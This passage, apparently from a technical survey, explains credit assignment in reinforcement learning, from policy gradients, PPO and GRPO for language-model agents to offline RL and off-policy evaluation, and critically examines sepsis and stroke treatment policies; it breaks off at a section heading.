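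The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the return. This does not change the average, because action probabilities always add up to 1:

Σₐ π(a | s) b ∇log π(a | s) = b ∇Σₐ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

With the average of 44.75 as the baseline, a run that pushes contributes 0.5 × (41.8 − 44.75) ≈ −1.5, and a run that eases contributes −0.5 × (47.7 − 44.75) ≈ −1.5. Every run now moves the policy in the right direction. In practice, each return also varies by chance, so some noise remains.

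The usual baseline is the state's value. The value of an action minus the value of the state is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour there. Programs commonly train a second network, called a critic, to estimate state values. The temporal-difference error δ is a one-step estimate of the advantage, and the λ-weighted version adds up the later errors, δ(t) + γλδ(t+1) + (γλ)²δ(t+2) + …

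### What PPO adds

The policy gradient applies only to the policy that produced the runs, so strictly a program should collect new runs after every update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017, lets the program reuse a batch for several updates while discouraging large changes. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

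min{ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A}

where "clip" holds ρ within the given range. If ε is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it beyond 12% adds nothing to the objective. For a bad action with the same probability, there is no further gain from going below 8%. This removes the incentive for a larger change but doesn't forbid one, because an update for one state can alter the same network's behaviour in others.

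### Why the noise grows with the horizon

Suppose the total reward is between 0 and 1 however long the task is. Each action adds a term ∇log π to the gradient estimate, and that term averages zero regardless of what happened before. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If no term has a variance above C, the variance of the estimate over H steps is at most CH. Longer tasks thus add noise but no information about the outcome, which is still a single number. Wei and colleagues note that the standard bounds grow with H³ if rewards instead accumulate at every step.

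One study measured how gradient noise grows with task length in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and controlling a running robot. Its noise scale, ν, is the variance of a gradient estimate from one run divided by the squared length of the average gradient. As the tasks went from 5 steps to 200, ν for a method without a critic rose from 13 to 533 for the pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 for the robot.

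With a batch of B runs and an unbiased method, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true gradient is about

1/√(1 + ν/B)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. For the robot with B = 64, the cosine is about 0.55 for the 5-step task and 0.125 for the 200-step task. The longer task needs nearly 1,800 runs per update to reach the same cosine as the shorter one.

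### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tried to remove the delay. Their method, RUDDER, trains a network on completed episodes to predict the final return from every partial sequence of states and actions. Each step's new reward is the change in that prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success is 0.5 at the start, stays at 0.5 after the first action, rises to 0.9 after the second and reaches 1 after the third. If we set aside the initial 0.5 as a constant, the three actions receive rewards of 0, 0.4 and 0.1. When the rewards are summed, the intermediate predictions cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping, so the total still depends only on the outcome and the best policy stays the same. Unlike shaping, which adds to the late reward, RUDDER replaces it.

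With a perfect redistribution, the expected sum of future rewards is zero at every step. The program can then compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned much faster than Monte Carlo and temporal-difference methods. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, mostly those with delayed rewards.

A poor predictor assigns the reward to the wrong steps. The final state often shows how things turned out, so the predictor may rely on that state alone and give the last step all the credit. It also needs enough successes and failures to learn from. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (Selvakumar, 2026) tested RUDDER on a task in which the first decision, whether to repair a watch, determined a return that arrived 50 steps later. RUDDER needed 3,327 episodes on average to choose correctly about 95% of the time, with a range of 1,603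 to 10,936 depending on the random seed. Selvakumar's own method, which tests statistically which parts of the state the actions control, took 1,532 episodes on average. That method relies on a small state that the program can observe completely.

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares how often an action precedes a given outcome with how often the policy takes that action overall. Suppose a policy in the workshop pushes half the time. Pushing wears the machine out in 50% of cases and easing in 10%, so it is worn out after 30% of weeks, and the manager had pushed in five sixths of those weeks. Pushing is therefore 0.833/0.5 ≈ 1.67 times as common in weeks that wear the machine out as it is overall, and multiplying this ratio by the overall risk of 30% gives back the 50% risk from pushing. An action that is equally common before every outcome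 has a ratio of 1 and gets no credit or blame, which removes much of the noise from irrelevant steps.

However, the program has to learn these ratios from data. They can also mislead when the outcome contains traces of earlier actions that didn't matter. If the final record shows which colour of label a worker used, the outcome identifies that choice, and the choice gets credit for the result. Selvakumar describes a later method, COCOA, that reduces this false credit by measuring how actions contribute to the rewarding event instead of to the exact state in which it occurred.

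### One score for a long task

Language models that work as agents, by searching the web or running commands, face an extreme form of the problem because their only reward is often a pass or a fail at the end of a long task. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, puts typical tasks at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software engineering set-up, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

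The most common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which uses no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25 before dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the task contributes nothing to the update.

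Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a wrong command on turn 3 makes an attempt fail, dozens of sensible turns after it get the same penalty, and a pointless search in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. Equal credit is noisy rather than biased, because pointless steps also occur in failed attempts. Their gains and losses cancel out over many runs, but long tasks need a very large number of runs for this to happen.

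A critic can reduce the number of attempts needed per update. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs. With a 4-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at batches of 128 and 512 attempts, but the two methods were within 0.6 points at 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts per update matched GRPO with 512 and used about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computing time because it had no critic to train.

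These figures come from one training run per setting, and PPO's critic had access to the grading tests, but the policy did not. In the simulated control tasks, PPO did about equally well with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline. With a low λ, which makes PPO rely heavily on the critic's estimates, it usually fell behind GRPO once batches were large, because larger batches reduce noise but not bias.

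#### Credit for single steps

Other methods keep GRPO's group of attempts and add credit for individual steps. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced GiGPO, which finds states that several attempts reached and compares what followed each action taken there. It requires no critic or extra runs. Three 2026 papers retrained GRPO and GiGPO as baselines, with mixed results: *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues), and *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues).

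| Source | Task | Model | GRPO (%) | GiGPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | Simulated household tasks | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.8 | 85.5 |
| Jung and colleagues | Average of household, shopping and search tasks | Qwen3.5-2B | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| Jung and colleagues | The same three tasks | Qwen3.5-4B | 60.1 | 59.9 |
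| Yin and colleagues | Multi-step document search | Qwen3-32B | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Yin and colleagues | Multi-step document search | Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| Yin and colleagues | Web research | Gemma4-E4B | 34.3 | 13.3 |

GiGPO depends on states recurring. In a simulated house, the agent opens the same cupboard in many attempts, but in an open-ended search two attempts rarely have the same history. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that GiGPO's step-level credit is unreliable when only a few attempts share a state, since each action's score may then be based on a single outcome. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by mixing step-level and whole-attempt credit in proportions that vary from step to step.

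PROVER, a method from Jung and colleagues, measures a step's effect by rerunning part of the task. A separate language model compares successful and failed attempts and picks a stretch of up to four turns that may have made the difference. The program then restores the states just before and just after that stretch and makes eight new attempts from each. If two attempts succeed from the earlier state and six from the later one, the stretch gets an extra credit of 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5.

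PROVER raised the average score from 54.1% to 59.4% with the 2-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 64.4% with the larger one. Neither giving GRPO the same number of extra attempts nor choosing the stretch at random helped. The model generated only 2% to 17% more text in training. But the margins of error come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

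Eight attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If the true success rate is 25% from both points, the measured difference has a standard error of about 0.22. PROVER counts negative differences as zero, so a stretch with no effect would still get an average bonus of about 0.09.

PROVER also requires an environment that can return to a saved state, which a live website or a customer's account usually cannot. This matters because, as Zhang shows, if the program restores the same state and changes only the action, the difference in outcomes estimates the action's effect. A score from a critic or another model only predicts that effect. If the written history omits something relevant, it may be impossible to tell from the text alone whether a step helped or did harm.

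Self-Credit, the method of Yin and colleagues, assigns credit to individual turns without needing to restore states. The model periodically summarises its work and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. In successful attempts, cited turns get more credit, and more still if similar turns appear only in successes. Turns that appear repeatedly in failures and never in successes get a larger penalty. On document search, Self-Credit reached 47.0% accuracy with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.3% for GRPO, and 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 27.7%.

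Part of that gain comes from the summaries, which keep long histories manageable. A method that used summaries but gave every step equal credit scored 36.9% and 32.1%, so step-level credit accounts for roughly 10 and 9 points of the gain. The test had only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points. Without the larger penalty for repeated failures, Self-Credit fell to 34.9% and 26.5%, and the smaller model searched excessively without committing to an answer.

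#### Better outcomes without better steps

A policy can succeed more often on a whole task without making better individual decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared the next actions a model chose in the same states before and after GRPO training. The trained model's action was better in 46.8% of states in a programming task and 42.8% in a grid game. On average, its actions were no better than before and possibly slightly worse.

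The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. It then completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, up from 22.9% before training, and the grid game 51.3% of the time, up from 38.6%. Recovery takes time, so the advantage shrank or reversed with fewer turns.

A policy like this can score well in a test that allows second attempts and still be unsafe where a first mistake, such as deleting a database, is irreversible. Exact rewards for each step largely corrected the weakness in the grid game, but few real tasks have them. Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of turns allowed during training, which improved performance across turn limits and reduced the decline in the quality of individual actions. A team can check for this weakness by testing a policy with tight turn limits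 and scoring its first irreversible action separately.

### Learning from past records alone

All these methods try actions and see what happens. Offline reinforcement learning has only past records, produced by a behaviour policy such as a hospital's doctors. Many offline methods build on Q-learning, which estimates the value q(s, a) of each action in each state and moves it towards

r + γ maxₐ′ q(s′, a′)

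Taking the maximum favours overestimates. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is, on average, about 1.54 too high. The update passes this error back to the previous state, where another maximum adds to it. With γ = 0.9 and fresh errors of the same size at every state, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 1.54 at the last decision, about 2.9 one step earlier, and up to 15.4 many steps earlier.

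A program that can act will try an overrated action, receive less reward than it estimated and lower the estimate, but a program trained only on fixed records cannot make this correction. The errors are also largest for the actions with the least data, so the program prefers those actions. As Wanjari (2026) explains in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, the resulting policy may confidently choose dangerous actions when it is used.

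#### Three ways to restrain the estimates

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) learns how likely the behaviour policy is to take each action, then takes the maximum estimated value over only the likely ones. A common rule keeps actions with at least 30% of the top action's probability. If doctors chose four treatments in 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of similar cases, the cut-off is 18% and only the first two remain. If the value estimates have independent standard normal errors, the largest error averages 0.56 for two treatments, compared with 1.03 for four. The frequent treatments also have smaller errors because they have more data. But BCQ can never recommend the 2% treatment in these cases, even if it is the best.

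Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows every action but lowers the estimates of those that look good without support from the records. It adds a penalty to the training objective:

log Σₐ exp q(s, a) − q(s, recorded action)

If the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has 8, the penalty is about 3.05. Reducing it pushes the untried action's estimate down and the recorded action's estimate up equally. The policy can prefer an untried action only if the evidence for that action outweighs the penalty. If the penalty is too strong, CQL undervalues rare but good actions. CQL also takes more computing than the alternatives when actions vary continuously, because the program must sample untried actions at every training step.

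Implicit Q-learning (IQL) never estimates the value of an untried action. It gives each state a value near the top of the range for its recorded actions, by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 10, their average is 5, but weighting underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates gives 9. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that did better than expected. IQL is fast and stable, but where good actions are scarce, the result may be close to plain behaviour cloning.

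Wanjari compared CQL, IQL and cloning on simulated robots, using records from a policy that was still learning. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, cloning scored 52 with a hopping robot, IQL 80 and CQL 83. Cloning did worse because it copied the early mistakes along with the later successes. The results for IQL and CQL varied by more than 20 points between random seeds, so the difference between them is too small to show which is better. A version of IQL that lowered the reward for actions far from any recorded example scored 99 and varied by 5 points, but it did not clearly improve on IQL with the other two robots.

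#### What the records must cover

If a program treats actions with little support in the records as bad, an approach called pessimism, the records need to cover only the states and actions of one good policy, and the program does about as well as the best policy they support. Without pessimism, the records must cover every policy that might look attractive, because overrating one action is enough to make the program choose a bad policy.

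One measure of coverage is the ratio of how often the new policy would take a given action in a given state to how often that state-action pair appears in the records. If a pair would make up 20% of the new policy's decisions but makes up only 0.1% of 50,000 recorded decisions, the ratio is 200, and the records contain just 50 examples of what the policy would do a fifth of the time. If the pair never appears in the records, the ratio is infinite and the records contain no evidence about that behaviour.

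A method based on temporal-difference updates can learn a good policy even if no patient in the records was treated according to all of it. If some patients received good treatment on the first day and others on the second, the method can combine the two, provided that the patients' states overlap in between. Monte Carlo returns and cloning cannot do this as easily, because Monte Carlo returns score an action by what actually followed it and cloning copies the recorded actions.

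Pessimism protects only against a lack of data. In the earlier blood pressure example, the records contain plenty of cases with and without fluid, so BCQ, CQL and IQL would all learn the misleading value of 10 that came from the unrecorded examination. These methods also need a setting for how cautious to be, and a team that cannot try the policy has to choose this setting using error-prone estimates from past records.

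### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on whether the program can try actions, what a run costs and what the records contain.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap simulator, frequent rewards | PPO with a critic | The policy exploits faults in the simulator |
| Cheap simulator, one late reward | Monte Carlo returns or GRPO with large batches | Noise, if the batch is too small for the horizon |
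| Expensive runs, one late reward | PPO with λ close to 1 | A poor critic misdirects the training |
| Long tasks, and the program can restore saved states | Extra runs from before and after key steps | Too few runs to measure an effect |
| Records only, of mixed quality and with varied actions | IQL or CQL, with cloning as a baseline | Missing information in the state |
| Records only, from a consistently good expert | Behaviour cloning | Unfamiliar states after a mistake |
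| Records only, with few good actions | Keep the existing rule and collect better data | A policy based on guesses |

It helps to try a method first on a small problem with a known answer, such as the corridor with the same delay as the real task. If the method can't find the right action there within the available number of runs, it is unlikely to do better on a harder problem with the same delay. A fair comparison on the real task requires the same amount of computation for each method and repeated training with several random seeds, because a method that usually fails can succeed once by luck.

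If both a simulator and records are available, the team can train an initial policy on the records and then improve it in the simulator. While the policy trains in the simulator, the team should track how often it enters states that the records don't cover, because its apparent success in those states depends entirely on the simulator.

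## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Before a learned policy is used to treat patients, the only evidence about it may be records of doctors' decisions, which often differ from the ones the policy would make. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how well the new policy would have done. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is easier than finding the best policy, because the records need to cover only the situations the new policy would reach. But a mistake in evaluation can do more harm, because people may use the estimate to decide whether to adopt the policy.

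### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gives more weight to the records that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Write μ for the behaviour policy, π for the new policy and R(τ) for the total reward of a run τ. The value of π is an average over the runs that π would produce. Multiplying and dividing by each run's probability under μ turns it into an average over the runs that μ did produce:

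Σ P(τ | π) R(τ) = Σ P(τ | μ) × [P(τ | π) / P(τ | μ)] × R(τ)

The ratio in brackets is the run's weight, w. The environment's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel and leave only the action probabilities:

w = π(a₁ | s₁)/μ(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂)/μ(a₂ | s₂) × …

With N records, the two usual estimates are

ordinary importance sampling: Σ wᵢRᵢ / N
weighted importance sampling: Σ wᵢRᵢ / Σ wᵢ

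Suppose the workshop's manager tosses a coin each week to decide whether to ease or push a good machine, and the owner wants to know what easing earns in a week. Each week of easing has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and each week of pushing has a weight of 0. If the manager happened to ease in 4 weeks out of 10, ordinary importance sampling gives 4 × 2 × 7/10 = 5.6, although easing always earns 7. The estimate is too low because the manager eased in fewer than half the weeks, and such errors average out over many sets of records. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight of 8 instead of by 10 and gives exactly 7.

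The weighted version is usually much steadier, but it is biased when there are few records. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return. The bias shrinks toward zero as the number of records grows.

Both versions need three conditions. The behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy would take. The evaluator must know the behaviour policy's probabilities, which in a hospital means estimating them. And the state must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, or the result will be confounded, as in the earlier example of the unrecorded examination.

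### Predicting the value with a model

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids weights by training a model to predict the new policy's return from each state and action. It starts with any estimate q, computes a target for each recorded step,

r + γ q(s′, π(s′))

fits the model to these targets, and repeats the process with the improved model. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for the starting states, using the actions that the policy would choose there.

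The target resembles the one in Q-learning but has no maximum, because the policy is fixed. This avoids the overestimates that the maximum produces, so a separate evaluation is more reliable than the values learned while training the policy.

Fitted Q-evaluation needs a model that can represent the true values, and records that cover what the policy would do. For models that are linear in d features, *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a closely related method is at most a constant times

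V_max/(1 − γ) × √[C(d + log(1/δ)) / n]

where V_max is the largest possible value, n is the amount of data and C measures how poorly the data cover the policy. If C is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as much data. The proof assumes that some setting of the model gives exactly the true values. If none does, more data will not remove the error.

### Combining weights and a model

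Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct it. With ρ for the ratio π(a | s)/μ(a | s) at one step, and hats for the model's predictions, the estimate from that step on is

V = v̂(s) + ρ[r + γV′ − q̂(s, a)]

where V′ is the same estimate from the next step on. Suppose a model of the workshop wrongly predicts that easing earns 6 a week. With the same ten weeks of records, the estimate is 6 + 4 × 2 × (7 − 6)/10 = 6.8, compared with 5.6 for ordinary importance sampling. Over many sets of records, it averages exactly 7. If the model had correctly predicted 7, the correction would be zero and errors in the weights would not matter.

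The estimate is therefore right in large samples if either the action probabilities or the model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the estimate's error depends on the product of their errors. According to Rawat, the estimate for a single decision is as precise as possible if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, this allows errors of very roughly 10% in each, because their product is only about 1%. If both are badly wrong, the method offers no protection, and it needs the same complete state as the other methods.

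### Why long tasks leave so little evidence

Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps. A new policy that always takes the same action in the same state will match a whole record with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching record has a weight of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of 0.

Even a million records would be too few. There is a 39% chance that none match, and ordinary importance sampling would then estimate the value as 0. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and a single successful record matches, the estimate is about 1.05, which is above the maximum. With two successful matches, it is 2.1. Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate within range, but it still averages over only one or two records.

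One improvement is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps when rewards arrive throughout the task, but not when the only reward comes at the end. If the Markov property holds, a method can instead weight single states and actions by how often each policy reaches them. According to Rawat, the best achievable error then grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the horizon.

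Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured the problem in sepsis records, with 25 possible treatments every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatments a learned policy recommended. Their records averaged 3.7 time steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because short records are easier to match. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

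### Effective sample size

When weights vary but few are exactly zero, counting matches is not enough. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If 100 records have equal weights, the effective sample size is 100. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other 99 have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size is 199²/10,099 ≈ 3.9, because one record provides about half the total weight.

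Dutta, Liu and Tang (2026) object to treating this number as a general measure of reliability in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*. The number depends only on the weights, but the estimate's error also depends on how much the outcomes vary. If every patient had the same outcome, the estimate would be the same however uneven the weights were. The number also does not measure the error of fitted Q-evaluation, which does not use the weights.

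Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals, which allow comparisons between methods. Simulations in which the true value is known can then test whether 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time. Confidence intervals are a better way to report uncertainty, but a low effective sample size is still a useful warning for methods that use weights. An interval calculated from 25 patients with short stays cannot show how the policy would treat patients who stay longer, and a narrow interval does not rule out confounding.

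### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It divides patients into 750 states and, every four hours, chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The developers estimated from intensive-care records how patients moved between states after each treatment. Returns ranged from −100 to +100 and depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days. After excluding treatments that doctors rarely gave, the developers solved the decision process directly.

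They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling and concluded that its treatments were, on average, reliably better than the doctors'. In a separate database, mortality was lowest among patients who had received the doses the policy recommended.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, showed that neither kind of evidence is reliable. They plotted mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses for a policy of their own. Mortality was lowest where the doses matched, but the curves had the same shape for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the doses that survivors received.

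The value estimates were also inconsistent. The learned policy scored higher than the doctors under a weighted doubly robust estimate, but not under a form of weighted importance sampling that used no model. Under that second method, the policy of never treating anyone scored highest. A purely model-based estimate put the learned policy's value at about 70, although preventing every death would have been worth only about 50 for patients with an average length of stay.

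In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues likewise found that never giving either drug usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied that this evaluation keeps only patients who received neither drug, and these are the healthiest. They argued that their own policy could not have benefited similarly, because it gave more vasopressors than the doctors did. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built a different model, using only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

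### Why withholding treatment can score well

The reply is right about which patients the estimate used, but importance sampling is supposed to correct for such differences. An example shows when this correction fails.

Suppose 500 patients have mild sepsis and 500 have severe sepsis. Doctors leave 90% of the mild cases and 10% of the severe cases untreated. Mild cases survive 95% of the time with or without treatment, while severe cases survive 70% of the time with treatment and 40% without. Overall, 81% of patients survive under the doctors' decisions, and 67.5% would survive if no one were treated.

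If the state does not include severity, each untreated patient seems to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so all 500 get the same weight. Of these patients, 450 are mild cases and 50 are severe, and 89.5% of the 500 survive. Never treating anyone therefore appears to be better than the doctors' care, although it would cause 135 more deaths.

If the state includes severity, each untreated mild case has a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1 and each untreated severe case has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is then the correct 67.5%, but it depends heavily on the 50 untreated severe cases. With three decisions of this kind in a row, the records would contain about 364 mild cases who were never treated but, on average, only 0.5 such severe cases. If the records contain no severe cases who were never treated, weighted importance sampling gives 95%.

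A policy that gives more vasopressors than doctors do can still score well because of hidden differences between patients. According to the developers' reply, more than 5% of doctors had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states, so in the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. Even at 5% per decision, only one patient in 8,000 would have treatment that matched the policy three times in a row.

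The developers also showed that their model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' own treatment, against an actual 22.5%. This confirms that the model reproduces the records, but it doesn't test predictions about treatments that doctors seldom chose.

Confounding can also make heavier treatment look better than it is. In *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022), Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues found that their policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave these patients the drugs only about 40% of the time. The records did not show when a family had decided to stop life-sustaining treatment, so a program learning from them may conclude that stopping the drug caused the death. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*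 (2026) warns that a policy that copies such withdrawals can still score well, because standard measures do not distinguish comfort care from treatment meant to save the patient.

### What followed

The developers of the AI Clinician said in 2019 that it was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective testing first. Later, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studied how doctors respond to its recommendations, and *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied how they respond to AI advice on sepsis more generally. How doctors respond to advice does not show whether the policy saves lives. None of the three human trials in Frost and colleagues' review of 50 studies concerned sepsis.

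New policies still rely mainly on past records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy built on a language model trained to imitate doctors. At each decision, the model generates several treatments, and a separately trained critic chooses among them. On patients not used in training, a doubly robust estimate put the policy 0.214 above the doctors on the study's reward scale (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Fitted Q-evaluation gave a consistent result. Limiting the critic to treatments that doctors might give also produced fewer extreme weights than letting it choose freely.

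The agreement between the two methods makes it less likely that the gain comes from a fault in one of them. But both used the same records and four-hour steps, so a timing error or a reason for treatment missing from the records could bias both estimates in the same way.

The result of even a basic comparison can depend on the estimator. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving sepsis patients intravenous fluid with never giving it, using a score on which lower is better. One estimator gave 66.3 for always and 67.2 for never, with widely overlapping intervals. Another, designed for data in which some actions are hidden, gave 62.1 and 68.6, with intervals that did not overlap. We cannot tell from the records which estimator is right, so a claim based on either should include both results.

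### A stronger observational study

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS) and checked their policy in several ways. All patients were already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first drug for raising blood pressure, and each hour the policy decided only whether to add a second drug, vasopressin. The researchers developed the policy with records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals, then tested it on records from 628 more patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 others.

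In the outside hospitals, the policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The policy's return, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). A second analysis, adjusted for measured differences between patients, found lower odds of death when the doctors' action agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate in the blood exceeds 4 mmol/L, did worse than the doctors.

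The researchers also tested for an association that should not exist, between agreement with the policy and whether patients died in odd- or even-numbered hours. They found no clear association. A clear one would have suggested a fault in the analysis.

Another check, the E-value, measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole result. If RR is the risk ratio, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1, then

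E = RR + √[RR(RR − 1)]

For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Here the risk ratio is about √0.81 = 0.9, and its inverse is 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. This gives E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46, so a factor that made both agreement with the policy and survival about 46% more likely could explain the entire association. For the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, E is only about 1.27.

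A hidden factor of that strength is plausible because the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and both could affect treatment and survival. The result also depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11.

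OVISS is stronger evidence than the AI Clinician study because its finding held across several groups of hospitals and the researchers tested more of the ways it could be wrong. It gives good reason to run a randomised trial of earlier vasopressin, but not to give the drug to 87% of patients now. The researchers say a trial must come before use at the bedside.

### A gain that came from prognosis

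*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a precise and statistically significant gain can disappear. The study used a Korean registry of 129,033 patients with ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients treated after national guidelines changed in 2018. For each patient, the policy chose among six options for preventing blood clots, once in the acute phase and once at discharge.

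The main outcome was disability after three months, scored from 0 to 6, where 6 is death. Rhee trained the policy with conservative Q-learning and used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate its advantage over doctors, repeating this 15 times on different splits of the data.

| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, mainly disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
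| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, with baseline prognosis removed | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening and prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, with baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 | 0.843 |

Rhee removed prognosis from the reward by training a model to predict each patient's disability from 743 measurements that did not include treatment. The corrected reward measured how much better or worse the patient did than predicted. The model explained about 70% of the variation in outcomes, so most of the original reward reflected how ill patients were at the start.

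All the gains were small, even before the correction. One point on the disability scale changes the reward by 1/6, so a gain of 0.0101 corresponds to about 0.06 of a point. The usual minimum for a clinically important improvement is one point.

#### Three misleading checks

Across about 450 training runs, the policies' learned values were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Anyone who relied on the learned values instead would have reported a far larger gain.

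Importance sampling was no better, even though each patient had only two decisions. Doctors chose some treatments so rarely that the largest weight was about 10¹⁵ and the effective sample size was 94 patients, 0.21% of the total. With the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, about eight times the apparent gain.

The gain of +0.0101 also had an E-value of 18.37, but this does not show that only an enormous hidden factor could explain the gain. Rhee calculated the risk ratio by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, so a tiny gain can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 1.46 in OVISS. Rhee also points out that an E-value addresses factors missing from the data, whereas the problem here was recorded severity that remained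 in the reward.

#### What the correction can and cannot show

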